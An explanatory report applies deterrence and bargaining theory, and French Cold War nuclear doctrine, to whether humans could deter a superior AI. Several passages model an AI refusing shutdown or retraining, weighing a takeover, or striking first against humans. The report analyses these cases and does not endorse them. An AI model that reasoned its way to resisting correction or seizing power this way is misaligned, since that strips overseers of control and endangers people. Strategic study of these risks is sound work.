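# How Weaker Parties Deter Stronger Ones, and Whether Humans Could Deter a Superior AI

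## What deterrence is and when a weaker party can use it

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A shopkeeper who puts up a camera is practicing deterrence, and so is a state that keeps an army to discourage attack. Most of the theory dates from the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were acquiring the means to destroy each other and strategists such as the American economist Thomas Schelling studied how threats on that scale could keep the peace. They argued that even a party certain to lose a war can deter a stronger one if it can inflict losses that outweigh what the stronger party would gain by winning.

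Researchers who study the risks of AI worry that future systems may pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and may come to outmatch human institutions in most of the abilities that matter in a conflict. This report calls such a system, or a group of them acting together, a superior AI. People who could not defeat a superior AI might still be able to give it reasons to leave them alone, and the experience of weak states that faced strong ones is the obvious place to look for such reasons.

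A better-known proposal also applies deterrence to AI, but between governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its datacenters. Humans trying to deter a superior AI would have to persuade the AI itself rather than a rival government.

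### Punishment and denial

A defender can deter an attacker by threatening harm in return for an attack (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial). In *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2025) gives sanctions and retaliatory air strikes as examples of punishment, and notes that a defender who relies on them accepts that it may be unable to stop the attacker from getting what it wants. Both kinds of deterrence aim to keep things as they are, whereas compellence uses a threat to make another party do something or stop something it is already doing.

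A weaker party has reason to favor punishment, because if it could reliably defeat an attack, it would hardly count as weaker. However, *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, draws on the military literature to argue that denial, when credible, tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate. It also acknowledges that denial may not deter at all unless it comes close to guaranteeing that the attack fails.

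### The basic condition

Give the status quo, the world in which nobody attacks, a value of zero. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if it succeeds and *p* its chance of succeeding. Let *C* be what retaliation would cost it and *q* the chance that retaliation comes. On average the attack is then worth *pG* − *qC*, and a threat deters it when

*p* × *G* < *q* × *C*

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the attacker has a 90% chance of taking it, and retaliation would do the attacker 1,000 in harm. The expected gain from attacking is 90. If the chance of retaliation is 5%, the expected harm is only 50 and the attacker goes ahead. At 10%, the expected harm is 100 and the attacker holds back. The threshold is 9%. So a threat can work even when the attacker thinks there is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen, provided the harm is large enough. This is much of the reason parties with few other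 options are drawn to threats of very large harm.

The same condition covers denial, which lowers *p*, the attacker's chance of success. Even if retaliation stayed at 5%, the defender could deter the attacker by cutting *p* from 90% to below 50%.

All four quantities are the attacker's estimates. McCallion stresses that deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives, so a weapon the attacker has never heard of adds nothing to *q*. The arithmetic also assumes that the attacker weighs costs and benefits at least well enough for them to affect what it does. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) rejects this assumption for an AI outside human control.

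### What a threat needs

The harm must be large to the attacker. Destroying something it does not value leaves *C* at zero, however terrible the threatening party thinks the destruction would be. This makes an AI harder to deter, because much of what people use to frighten one another, such as poison gas, may do nothing to a machine.

The means of retaliation must also survive an attack. An attacker chooses when to strike, and a sensible one will target the defender's weapons first. The defender therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after the opponent's best first attack. According to McCallion, the number, quality and survivability of their weapons eventually gave both Cold War superpowers this capability, and neither could hope to disarm the other by surprise.

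The threat must also be credible. An attacker may doubt that the defender is able to carry it out, or willing to. Britain and France failed to deter Germany from invading Poland in 1939. In the nuclear age, willingness became harder to establish than ability, because carrying out the threat could lead to the defender's own destruction. People could reasonably wonder whether an American president would risk the destruction of Washington to defend Berlin.

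Communication matters because the attacker has to know which act will bring the harm. MIRI breaks this requirement down in a seven-item checklist for testing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The defender needs a line that it can state clearly, that it can see someone crossing, and that the attacker cannot get around on the way to what the defender fears. An attack that nobody notices or can trace carries almost no risk of retaliation.

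*q* depends on several of these requirements, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose the defender retaliates only if it notices the attack, its weapons survive and it then decides to use them. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, *q* is 12.5%, which is enough to deter in the example above. If each has a 40% chance, *q* is 6.4%, which is not enough. A defender can therefore lose its deterrent through several small weaknesses, even if none of them looks fatal by itself.

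The last requirement is assurance, the promise, implied in every threat, that the harm will not follow if the other party complies. Schelling's example, which McCallion quotes, is a gunman's warning, "One more step and I'll shoot", which works only if the other man believes that stopping will save him. Deterrence depends on how much riskier it is to attack than to hold back. If the attacker in the example sees a 10% chance of retaliation but also a 4% chance of suffering the same harm when it behaves, attacking adds only six percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of 60 against a temptation of 90, so it attacks. By this reasoning, an AI that expects humans to shut it down whatever it does has very little to lose by acting first.

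### What a stronger opponent changes

An attacker's strength raises *p*, because a stronger attacker is more likely to win. It lowers *q*, because a stronger attacker is better at finding and destroying the means of retaliation, or at hiding what it has done. It also lowers *C*, because a stronger attacker can absorb or repair more of the damage.

Some of these changes are more serious than others. A probability cannot rise above one, so an opponent whose chance of victory rises from 90% to 100% adds only 10 to its expected gain, and the chance of retaliation the defender needs rises only from 9% to 10%. No similar limit stops the chance of retaliation (*q*) or the harm it would do (*C*) from falling. If the harm falls from 1,000 to 200, the defender needs a better than 50% chance of retaliation. If it falls to 100, even certain retaliation only cancels out the opponent's expected gain.

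The prize can also grow. If the attacker could get ten times as much value from what it seizes, *G* would rise from 100 to 1,000, and at the original odds the threat would need a better than 90% chance of being real. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the corresponding point with a formal model of human leverage, in which any fixed loss that humans can impose on an AI shrinks relative to what a more capable AI can produce.

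A weaker party therefore needs to threaten a harm that stays large as its opponent grows stronger. It must be able to keep the means of inflicting that harm, and its opponent must believe it would carry out the threat. Where it can, it should also make an attack more likely to fail.

### War as a failed bargain

The condition assumes that the attacker either attacks or doesn't, but opponents can also make a deal. The standard account of when they do is the bargaining model of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen when fighting is so destructive that both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in.

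In Fearon's illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

If the fight is uneven and one side is 90% likely to win, war is worth $70 to that side (90% of the $100 at stake, minus the $20 cost of fighting). It will accept nothing less, so the weaker side can keep at most $30. Both sides would still prefer some deal to fighting. But if fighting cost the stronger side only $2, it would hold out for $88, and the weaker side could keep at most $12. In this model, each extra dollar of harm the weaker side can inflict raises the most it can keep by a dollar.

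So the model gives some reason to expect peace between unequal parties, though it gives no reason to think the peace will be a good one. Mohseni concludes that humans and AI could reach a peaceful settlement that both accept but that still leaves humans worse off than they were before AI.

Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why wars happen even though a better deal is always available. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a motive to exaggerate. If both are certain of winning, each demands $80 of the $100, and no split will satisfy them both. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them would have reason to break it later.

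The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both failures are especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of military victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Some people may also insist that an AI could only be docile, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 100%.

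The commitment problem arises because AI is expected to keep getting stronger. Suppose the $100 arrives every year for ten years, the winner of a war gets all the remaining payments, and each side again pays $20 to fight. Today humans have an even chance of winning. Next year, after a jump in capabilities, the AI will have a 90% chance. Fighting today is worth $480 to the humans. If they wait, the AI can expect $790 from a war over the last nine years, so it will leave them at most $110. Even if it also gives them all of the first year's money, they end up with $210. Both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to share more generously later, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong.

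Humans who reason like this have a reason to strike early, which gives an AI that expects it a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each side is tempted to go first even if both would rather cooperate. Following later work by Fearon, Goldstein thinks gradual shifts in power are easier to bargain over than sudden ones. An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over because whichever side concedes on it loses power by doing so.

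A deterrent that stayed effective as the AI grew stronger would change these sums. If humans could still inflict $500 of harm next year instead of $20, a war over the last nine years would be worth $310 to the AI, and it would have reason to leave humans as much as $590, which is better for them than fighting today. A lasting ability to retaliate therefore protects the weaker side later and also removes its reason to start a war now.

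### An AI's choice between seizing power and keeping the peace

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When Should We Worry about AI Power-Seeking?* (2025), set out a comparison of this sort from the AI's side. An AI that might "go rogue", meaning that it might seek power in harmful ways its makers did not intend, compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue one. Much depends on how likely the rogue option is to succeed. The rest depends on how the AI values the outcomes:

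- satisfaction: how good it finds the peaceful option
- ambition: how much it values what success would bring
- inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She weighs how much she likes her current job against how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live on the run. She may also object to lying and stealing, and she will consider the risk of prison.

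Carlsmith's failure aversion resembles *C*, except that it covers only the harm the attacker suffers if it fails, just as the employee goes to prison only if her plan fails. Suppose, using the earlier numbers and leaving inhibition aside, that a failed takeover means a loss of 1,000 for the AI. With a 90% chance of success, the AI expects to gain 90 and lose 100, so it does not attempt a takeover. At 95% it expects to gain 95 and lose 50, which makes the attempt worthwhile, and at 99% it expects to gain 99 and lose only 10. Harm that follows only from failure deters less as the attacker becomes surer of success, while retaliation that can reach a successful attacker does not weaken in this way. A defender that expects to lose therefore has more use for threats that would still harm the attacker after it wins.

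Carlsmith uses this to analyze the classic argument for AI catastrophe. An AI that could take over the world very easily, by many different routes, would hardly need to consider failure and could choose a route that its inhibitions allowed. Almost any advantage from holding power would then be enough reason to try. If takeover is harder, much more depends on what the AI wants and what it stands to lose. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), discusses a stock example in which an AI seizes the world just to make doubly sure that it has produced one paperclip. If the attempt has even a 1% chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the plan makes much less sense.

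Making peace more attractive can partly substitute for a threat. With a 5% chance of retaliation, the original attack was still worth 40, which is better than a status quo set at zero, but an AI that valued continued peace at 50 would hold back. People who discussed the 2024 essay disagreed about how much an AI would value peace, which nobody can settle without knowing what the AI wants. Matthew Barnett argued that an AI could get rich lawfully by selling its labor, so a takeover might not be worthwhile even if it were easy. Another commenter argued that peace would be worth close to nothing to such an AI because its values would barely overlap with human ones.

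### Where the models stop working

Goldstein limits this reasoning to AIs with broadly human-level power, which he describes as a wide "middle" of the range. Much weaker systems pose little danger. Strategic models explain little about much stronger ones, because the cost of a conflict to the stronger side shrinks as the gap widens. A person who steps on an ant-hill, for example, risks almost nothing. In the terms used above, *q* × *C* is effectively zero.

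A much weaker party can still deter a stronger one if it can do something the stronger one minds. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts with a far stronger AI on which humans can still impose credible sanctions, and holds that a vast disparity in strength does not guarantee catastrophe by itself. People are far more intelligent than wasps, yet they walk around a wasps' nest because wasps sting, though they hire someone to destroy the nest when it is in their way.

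## Deciding whether to prevent an act or to force one

Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence in 1960. A party complies with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, whereas a compellent threat requires it to make a change, such as pulling back troops or giving up an island. Wasps, for example, can keep people away from a nest by stinging them, but they couldn't make people move the nest to a better tree.

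Many of the things people want from AI systems sound like compellence rather than deterrence. An AI told not to seize the power grid only has to hold back, but one told to accept shutdown, accept retraining or hand back control has to give up something it already has. If compelling is harder than deterring, people might have enough leverage to prevent a superior AI from taking over but not enough to make it keep accepting correction.

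### Why compellence is usually harder

Schelling thought compellent threats, which are meant to force an act, were harder to believe than deterrent threats, which are meant to prevent one. A party that makes a deterrent threat can wait, because the attacker has to start the fight. But if the target of a compellent threat does nothing, the party that made the threat has to start the fight, and the target may doubt that it will.

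A deterrent threat can also stand indefinitely, but a target that has to act can stall, so Schelling concluded that compellent threats need a deadline. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) reports that they rarely carry an explicit one, because leaders like to keep their options open. Stalling would be especially useful to an AI that was growing stronger, since any threat against it would weaken as the weeks passed.

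Other scholars whom Sechser cites offer psychological explanations. Robert Art argued that compellence humiliates its target. A party that hands over territory gives in publicly, while one that refrains from attacking can say it never planned to attack. People also tend to mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain. These points may not apply to an AI, which may have no pride to hurt and may weigh losses and gains equally.

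By contrast, any party that thinks ahead could fear further demands. Barry Posen pointed out that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike giving in to a deterrent one, invites another. If an AI accepts one round of retraining, people learn that the threat works and may want a second round.

### How often compellent threats have worked

Sechser searched histories and older datasets for compellent threats between states from the end of the First World War to 2001, and found 210. A threat counted only if one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats against rebels and threats between states already at war. He also left out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet done so.

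A threat succeeded if the target met the main substance of the demands. If the target refused and then lost the territory in a war, the threat failed, even though the challenger got what it wanted.

| Threats | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18% |
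| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 13% |

These figures cannot show that compellence is harder than deterrence, because Sechser collected no deterrent threats for comparison. Such threats would be hard to collect, since some of the most important ones work without anyone stating them. The claim that compellence is harder therefore rests more on argument than on counts of cases. The table also shows only one factor at a time. States choose when to make threats, and a weak state probably threatens a strong one only when it has good reason to expect a concession.

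Even so, it is odd that stronger challengers did worse. The American record is no better. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser reviews 19 American attempts at compellence and, after reclassifying three doubtful successes, puts the success rate at about a quarter both during and after the Cold War.

His explanation is that nothing stops a powerful state from making further demands. The target therefore resists even a modest demand, hoping that a reputation for resisting will discourage the next one. A challenger could compensate by asking for less or by offering something in return. But *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so offer too little.

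Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is Finland. In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a naval base, a new border near Leningrad and several islands. He recounts how Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns might give up this island or that one. Finland refused, fought for more than three months, and ceded more than Stalin had first asked for. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Sechser adds that a powerful challenger is also tempted to demand more and run a greater risk of refusal, so some of the failures may come from the size of the demands.

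People are currently the strong challengers in their dealings with AI. They can retrain a system as often as they like, so the system has the same reason Finland had to doubt that one concession would be the last. If an AI later became the stronger party, people would have the same reason to resist its demands.

Nuclear weapons do not seem to help much with compellence either. Of the six successful threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, only a Soviet threat to France in 1956 plausibly raised the possibility of nuclear use. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, analyzed the compellent threats statistically, allowing for possible selection effects, and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, they argue that a target gives way when it expects the challenger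 either to take what it wants by force anyway or to hurt it more than it can bear. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking and holding territory, and using them would have serious consequences for the user.

Kroenig (2013) replies that the dataset must be flawed if it makes weakness look like an advantage. Using another dataset, he finds that states with nuclear superiority win more of their crises. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) think both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions, mainly because most studies do not deal adequately with strategic selection.

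If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a threat to wreck the world's datacenters would be a poor way to make an AI accept retraining, because carrying it out would not retrain the AI and would hurt the people who did it. The same threat might still deter the AI from attacking them.

### Whether oversight needs the harder kind

A correction to an AI that is agreed in advance is a standing rule rather than a new demand, so it need not require compellence. This matters because human oversight would suffer if every correction did. A president whose term ends gives up as much power as one forced out by a crowd, but everyone knew the date, so leaving on time is not humiliating and sets no new precedent.

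Sechser's classification supports the reply. He treats a threat as deterrent if the target can comply by doing nothing. He therefore excludes the 1996 dispute in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an islet and warning each other to drop their claims. Whichever side had just planted a flag only needed the other to stay away.

By this test, an AI running on machines that people control can comply with a shutdown by not interfering while somebody cuts the power. People could then support oversight with deterrent threats, such as "do not tamper with the switch" and "do not copy yourself elsewhere". Once the AI has taken over the machines, people would have to force it to act, while the AI would only have to deter them. The side that physically controls the hardware therefore has the easier task.

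But an AI that wants to avoid retraining has just as much to gain by breaking a rule against resisting it as by refusing a demand to submit to it. The AI may also not see the rule as deterrence. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made this point about American threats to protect Taiwan in the 1950s. The United States saw the threats as deterrence, but China saw them as an attempt to force it to accept the division of its country.

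Mohseni has a formula for how much an AI would have to care about people to accept correction. Suppose people value control over the AI, that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all of it, and that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. People then end up better off than before AI only if

*α* ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

Here *α* is the weight the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the weight people give to control. *ρ* is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, and *g* is how much the AI's goal is worth to it under the agreement. The formula compares what the AI loses by accepting correction, (1 − *α*)*ρg*, with what it gains from people having the control they want, *αc*. The AI must therefore care more about people to accept oversight that works better. For example, if *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, raising the chance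 of correction from 10% to 90% raises the required *α* from about 0.17 to 0.64.

A standing rule avoids several of the difficulties of compellence as long as people remain in control, but the threat behind it must still outweigh what the AI would lose by complying.

### Why compliance has to be worth something

Assurance matters here for the same reason as in deterrence, but complying now has a cost of its own. Call that cost *L*, and let *r* be the chance that the threatened harm follows even if the AI complies. With *q* and *C* as before, the AI does better to comply when

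*L* < (*q* − *r*) × *C*

Suppose an AI values avoiding retraining at 30, and people threaten to destroy facilities that it values at 100 unless it submits to retraining. If it expects an 80% chance of losing the facilities when it refuses, it will comply only if it thinks the chance of losing them even after complying is below 50%.

Permanent shutdown is the hardest thing to force an AI to accept. Suppose the AI values its future at 100, and people threaten to destroy it unless it shuts down permanently. If it complies, it loses all 100. If it refuses and resistance has a 10% chance of working, it loses 90 on average, so it refuses even though it will very likely be destroyed. Even if resistance were hopeless, the AI would gain nothing by complying. To get compliance, people would have to threaten something the AI minds more than shutdown, or make shutdown less of a loss, for example by storing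 the system so that they could restart it later. Forcing a week's pause would be far easier because the AI would lose much less by complying.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less credible, so powerful states depend on a reputation for restraint. Likewise, an AI would have little reason to trust people who could erase it whenever they liked, unless they had a record of leaving compliant systems alone.

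Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One worry is that intentions change, because officials leave office or change their minds. The same would be true of an AI company that promised not to shut down a well-behaved system. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could make its promise believable by making itself unable to break it. That remedy does not work well for oversight, because people would have to give up the ability to shut the AI down, which is what they were trying to keep.

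### When one side is growing stronger

An AI that is growing stronger has a similar problem with its own promises, because a more capable version of it, perhaps with different values after further training, will decide whether to keep them. Patell and Guest credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause a conflict even when both sides know everything about each other. So better information about the AI would not be enough to prevent a conflict.

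Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may help to build their own successors. The incentive to attack early grows with the size of the expected shift and the weaker side's present chance of winning. A faster shift strengthens this incentive because the side losing ground has less time to find allies or reach a settlement. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift of this kind. Goldstein thinks self-improvement, like an off-switch, would be difficult to bargain over.

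A small change to the previous section's example of $100 a year for ten years shows how this could lead both sides to war. Suppose that striking first raises a side's chance of winning today's war from 50% to 60%, and that the odds stay even if both sides strike at once.

- If the AI waits, people can expect $580 from attacking and at most $210 from waiting.
- If the AI attacks, they can expect $480 from attacking too and $380 from waiting.

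People do better by attacking in both cases. The AI would prefer to wait if people left it alone, because waiting would then be worth at least $790 to it. But an AI that can work out that people do better by attacking will expect an attack, and then it does better by attacking too ($480, against $380 for waiting). Waiting is better for the AI only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 68%. Each side also expects $580 from a surprise attack, so no division of the $1,000 could give both sides that much.

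Mohseni's result on commitment covers a milder case, in which people can halt AI development instead of going to war. Suppose people get 60 out of 100 under today's arrangement. A more capable AI would raise the total to 1,000, but it would leave people only 30 because it no longer needed them. So they halt development and keep their 60. Both sides would do better if development went ahead and people got 100 and the AI 900, but the AI cannot commit today to giving people that much later. Mohseni proves that if people would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. If the AI could commit to a later share, people would halt only when going ahead could not benefit both sides.

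Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni worked through an example with a grid of possible futures. When the AI did not care about people at all (*α* = 0), people halted wastefully in 65% of those futures. At *α* = 0.8 the figure rose to 86%, because the AI already gave people everything in the first period, so they had more to lose. Wasteful halts fell to 43% at 0.99 and disappeared by 0.998. These percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example and are not forecasts. Mohseni also assumes that people can always halt and keep what they have, but a real AI might act before they could.

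A commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible, would help in both cases. But it would have to bind a party that might later outwit its enforcers. Its terms would also reflect the balance of power when the two sides agreed on them, so Mohseni recommends building such devices while people can still halt development. Patell and Guest expect that sums that look enormous today could seem trivial after an AI-driven boom, so a penalty set now might be too small. They are more hopeful when the side losing ground is unsure what the rising power will be able or want to do. That side can hold off without being certain that it is safe, so a promise may only need to make an attack on it look less likely.

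## How France planned to deter a stronger power

For most of the Cold War, France faced a Soviet Union with more than four times its population and vastly more nuclear weapons. French strategists concluded that France could deter an attack without matching Soviet strength if it could destroy a few dozen Soviet cities, because conquering France would not be worth losing them. They called this *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak. France demanded only that the Soviet Union not attack, which is easier to enforce than a demand that it take some action.

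### The officers behind the idea

Admiral Raoul Castex published an article on the atomic bomb in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, that already contained parts of the argument. Pierre Gallois, an air force officer, described reading it as an epiphany. In April 1956, Gallois brought secret NATO documents to a Paris hotel and discussed nuclear strategy with Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of office. De Gaulle concluded that a French force only needed to be able to tear an arm off an attacker. Gallois made the idea famous with a book in 1960.

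General Charles Ailleret, who supervised the first French nuclear test that year, argued that a given share of national income would buy France more defense as nuclear weapons than as extra conventional units (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1975). He later argued in print for a force that could strike in any direction, since nobody could know who the enemy would be in 20 years. General André Beaufre studied how a third nuclear power would complicate a crisis between the two superpowers, and Lucien Poirier, then a colonel, worked on how France should move from conventional fighting to using nuclear weapons. Fried (2026), in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, notes that Gallois, Ailleret, Beaufre and Poirier became known as the "four generals of the apocalypse". Most of the French high command disliked the project, which took money from conventional forces.

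De Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and made the idea national policy. He doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for France now that Soviet missiles could reach them, so he wanted a force that France could use alone. In 1964 he argued that a country, like a man, can die only once, so deterrence exists as soon as a state can mortally wound an attacker, is determined to do it, and has convinced the attacker of both.

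However, France began ordering the weapons before it had developed the theory. Pelopidas and Philippe (2021) show in *Unfit for purpose* that France signed the contract for a prototype of its nuclear bomber, the Mirage IV, in April 1957, a year before it formally decided to test a bomb. The doctrine was partly a justification for a force already on order. This is a reason to check the reasoning and the hardware separately.

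### What France was worth to an attacker

*French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland, 1985) describes proportional deterrence, the rule that a weak state can deter a strong one if it can do more damage than conquering it would be worth. In terms of the basic condition, France could assume that the Soviet Union would win (*p* close to 1) and rely on the prize, *G*, being modest.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (1964) argued that the Soviet Union might accept losing 20 million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but would hardly accept such losses for France. Gallois applied the same logic to a smaller country. If Hungary had been able to inflict destruction equal to three Hiroshimas in November 1956, he thought, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of sending in its army. That is a guess, and perhaps a hopeful one, because Moscow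 also had the rest of its bloc to think about and may have had much more at stake than Hungary.

Gallois at first argued that French retaliation only had to do enough damage to cancel the attacker's expected gain. Within a few years he, Beaufre and de Gaulle were all calling for damage out of proportion to that gain. Some margin was sensible, because nobody in Paris knew how much Soviet leaders thought France was worth.

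De Gaulle also used a different measure. In January 1963 he told his ministers that France should be able to kill as many Russians as there were French people, and on another occasion he spoke of a quarter or half of the Russian population. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that these statements imply between 30 and 60 million deaths. But proportional deterrence depends only on what an attacker would gain, and the number of French people measures what France would lose. A conqueror might value a country of 48 million people at far less than 48 million of its own lives.

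### Why the balance of forces drops out

When two tank armies meet, the ratio between them matters, because each side's tanks destroy the other's. A bomb aimed at a city does not have to defeat anything comparable. If it destroys the center of Leningrad, the damage is the same whether the Soviet Union owns 500 bombs or 10,000. Gallois called this the equalizing power of the atom. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared it to the old American joke about the revolver: God made big nations and little ones, but "Dr. Teller made them all the same size again". (Edward Teller was a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb.)

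The argument works only for some targets. A state that wants to destroy missile silos needs many accurate weapons, and the silos may be empty when the weapons hit. So the French rejected counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's means of retaliation, and aimed at cities. Their first bomb had a yield of around 60 kilotons, which was enough to destroy a city center, though the Soviet Union had built a bomb designed for 100 megatons.

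The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known general argument for the equalizer in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that comparing arsenals makes sense when weapons have to fight other weapons. Once a state can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to its opponent, more weapons add little on either side. Waltz also relied less on exact calculations than the French did. He thought even a doubtful prospect of retaliation should make an attacker cautious, because miscalculating against a nuclear state could lose it its cities, a far greater loss than a failed conventional campaign. He concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful, a claim that is much disputed.

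Both versions assume that some weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. The attacker's strength matters again here, because its missiles can destroy bombers on the ground and its air defenses can shoot them down.

### The sum in Gallois's manner

Suppose the attacker would accept losing at most four large cities to conquer France. France has 36 bombers, the number it put into front-line service in the 1960s, and keeps 24 ready, each with a different city as its target. If all 24 take off and half reach their targets, the attacker can expect to lose 12 cities. That is more than it would accept, so it does not attack.

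| Situation | Bombers left to take off | Share that gets through | Cities lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 | 50% | 12 |
| Attacker has ten times as many warheads but leaves the bombers alone | 24 | 50% | 12 |
| Attacker improves its air defenses | 24 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Attacker destroys three-quarters of the bombers first | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Attacker does both | 6 | 12.5% | 0.75 |

The second row shows the equalizer, and the three rows below show ways to defeat it. In all three, the expected loss falls below four cities, so France's deterrent fails, even though a bomb that arrives does as much damage as before.

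The table also assumes that France is certain to retaliate. In the starting case, the attacker is deterred only if it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that the French president would order retaliation.

In a classified 1959 note cited by Pelopidas and Philippe, the French air force assumed a joint attack with the Americans and British on 20 Soviet cities. It estimated that about 40 bombers would be enough if France took responsibility for two of the targets. To overcome Soviet air defenses alone, France would need at least 316, which the air force dismissed as not credible. France bought the smaller force and publicly described it as an independent deterrent.

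### Could the force survive and arrive?

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that France planned a fleet of 50 bombers, with 12 always in the air, 12 on four-minute alert, 12 able to leave within 45 minutes and the rest in maintenance. Concrete shelters were meant to protect the aircraft on the ground against anything short of a direct nuclear hit.

Pelopidas and Philippe are scathing about the result. They calculate that a Mirage IV still had about 1,350 miles to fly to Moscow after meeting its tanker, but carried fuel for 860 at most. A year after the bomber entered service, improved Soviet missiles forced it to fly at low level, which halved its range. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that its bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a city such as Kiev or Leningrad. Even if each of the 36 aircraft had bombed a different city and killed 130,000 people, the total would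 have been under 5 million, far fewer than de Gaulle had in mind.

Five million deaths might still have outweighed the value to the Soviet Union of taking France, so the French force might have deterred an attack despite the shortfall in harm. Its vulnerability to a first strike was a more serious problem. In 1972 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that a surprise Soviet missile attack would very probably destroy all 18 of France's land-based missiles, and that the bombers' chances were very poor even if France had dispersed them in time. France had no system to warn it of incoming missiles. The committee concluded that France could use the force only by striking first, which it could hardly imagine France doing.

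After choosing a site in southeastern France for the missile silos, strategists argued that destroying them would take so large a nuclear attack that nobody could mistake it for a limited one, and that France would respond with everything it had left. This threat required some retaliatory forces to survive the attack. Gallois himself insisted on this, and in 1963 he privately told an American intelligence source that the bomber force was already obsolete. France's lasting solution was to put missiles on submarines, and Pelopidas and Philippe date a credible French deterrent to 1974 at the earliest, when the third submarine was in service.

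### Would a president trade Paris for revenge?

Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of France's Atomic Energy Commission, raised this objection with de Gaulle in July 1959, before France had tested a bomb. He wrote that a few tens of hydrogen bombs could wipe France out as a nation, so using the French weapons first, even against an invasion, would be "national suicide". The American political scientist Robert Lieber also argued that the contest of wills was unequal, because France was threatening damage while facing annihilation. Soviet leaders evidently saw it the same way. When President Georges Pompidou visited their strategic missile command in 1970, Leonid Brezhnev invited him to turn a launch key and then told him he had just destroyed France.

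So the balance of forces still matters, because it affects the defender's willingness to carry out its threat. Extra Soviet warheads did nothing to protect Leningrad, but they increased the damage France would suffer in return for attacking it, and a Soviet planner could expect a French president to know that.

Gallois replied that any attacker will be deterred unless it is completely sure France will not retaliate. His conclusion is too strong. In the example above, where the attacker risks 12 cities for a prize worth four, a 10% chance of retaliation would not deter it. The same chance would deter it if France could do damage worth more than 40 cities. Gallois's argument is therefore stronger the more destructive France's weapons are, and it was weakest in the 1960s, when France most needed it.

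The French had other replies:

- They would retaliate only for the country's survival, when they would have little left to protect. Gallois thought that democracies could make such threats only for an absolutely vital cause.
- After a French strike the Soviet Union might hold back, because destroying France would also destroy the prize.
- One person would decide. Fried links de Gaulle's introduction of direct presidential elections to this point, since he thought that only a leader chosen by the whole nation could have the authority to give such an order.
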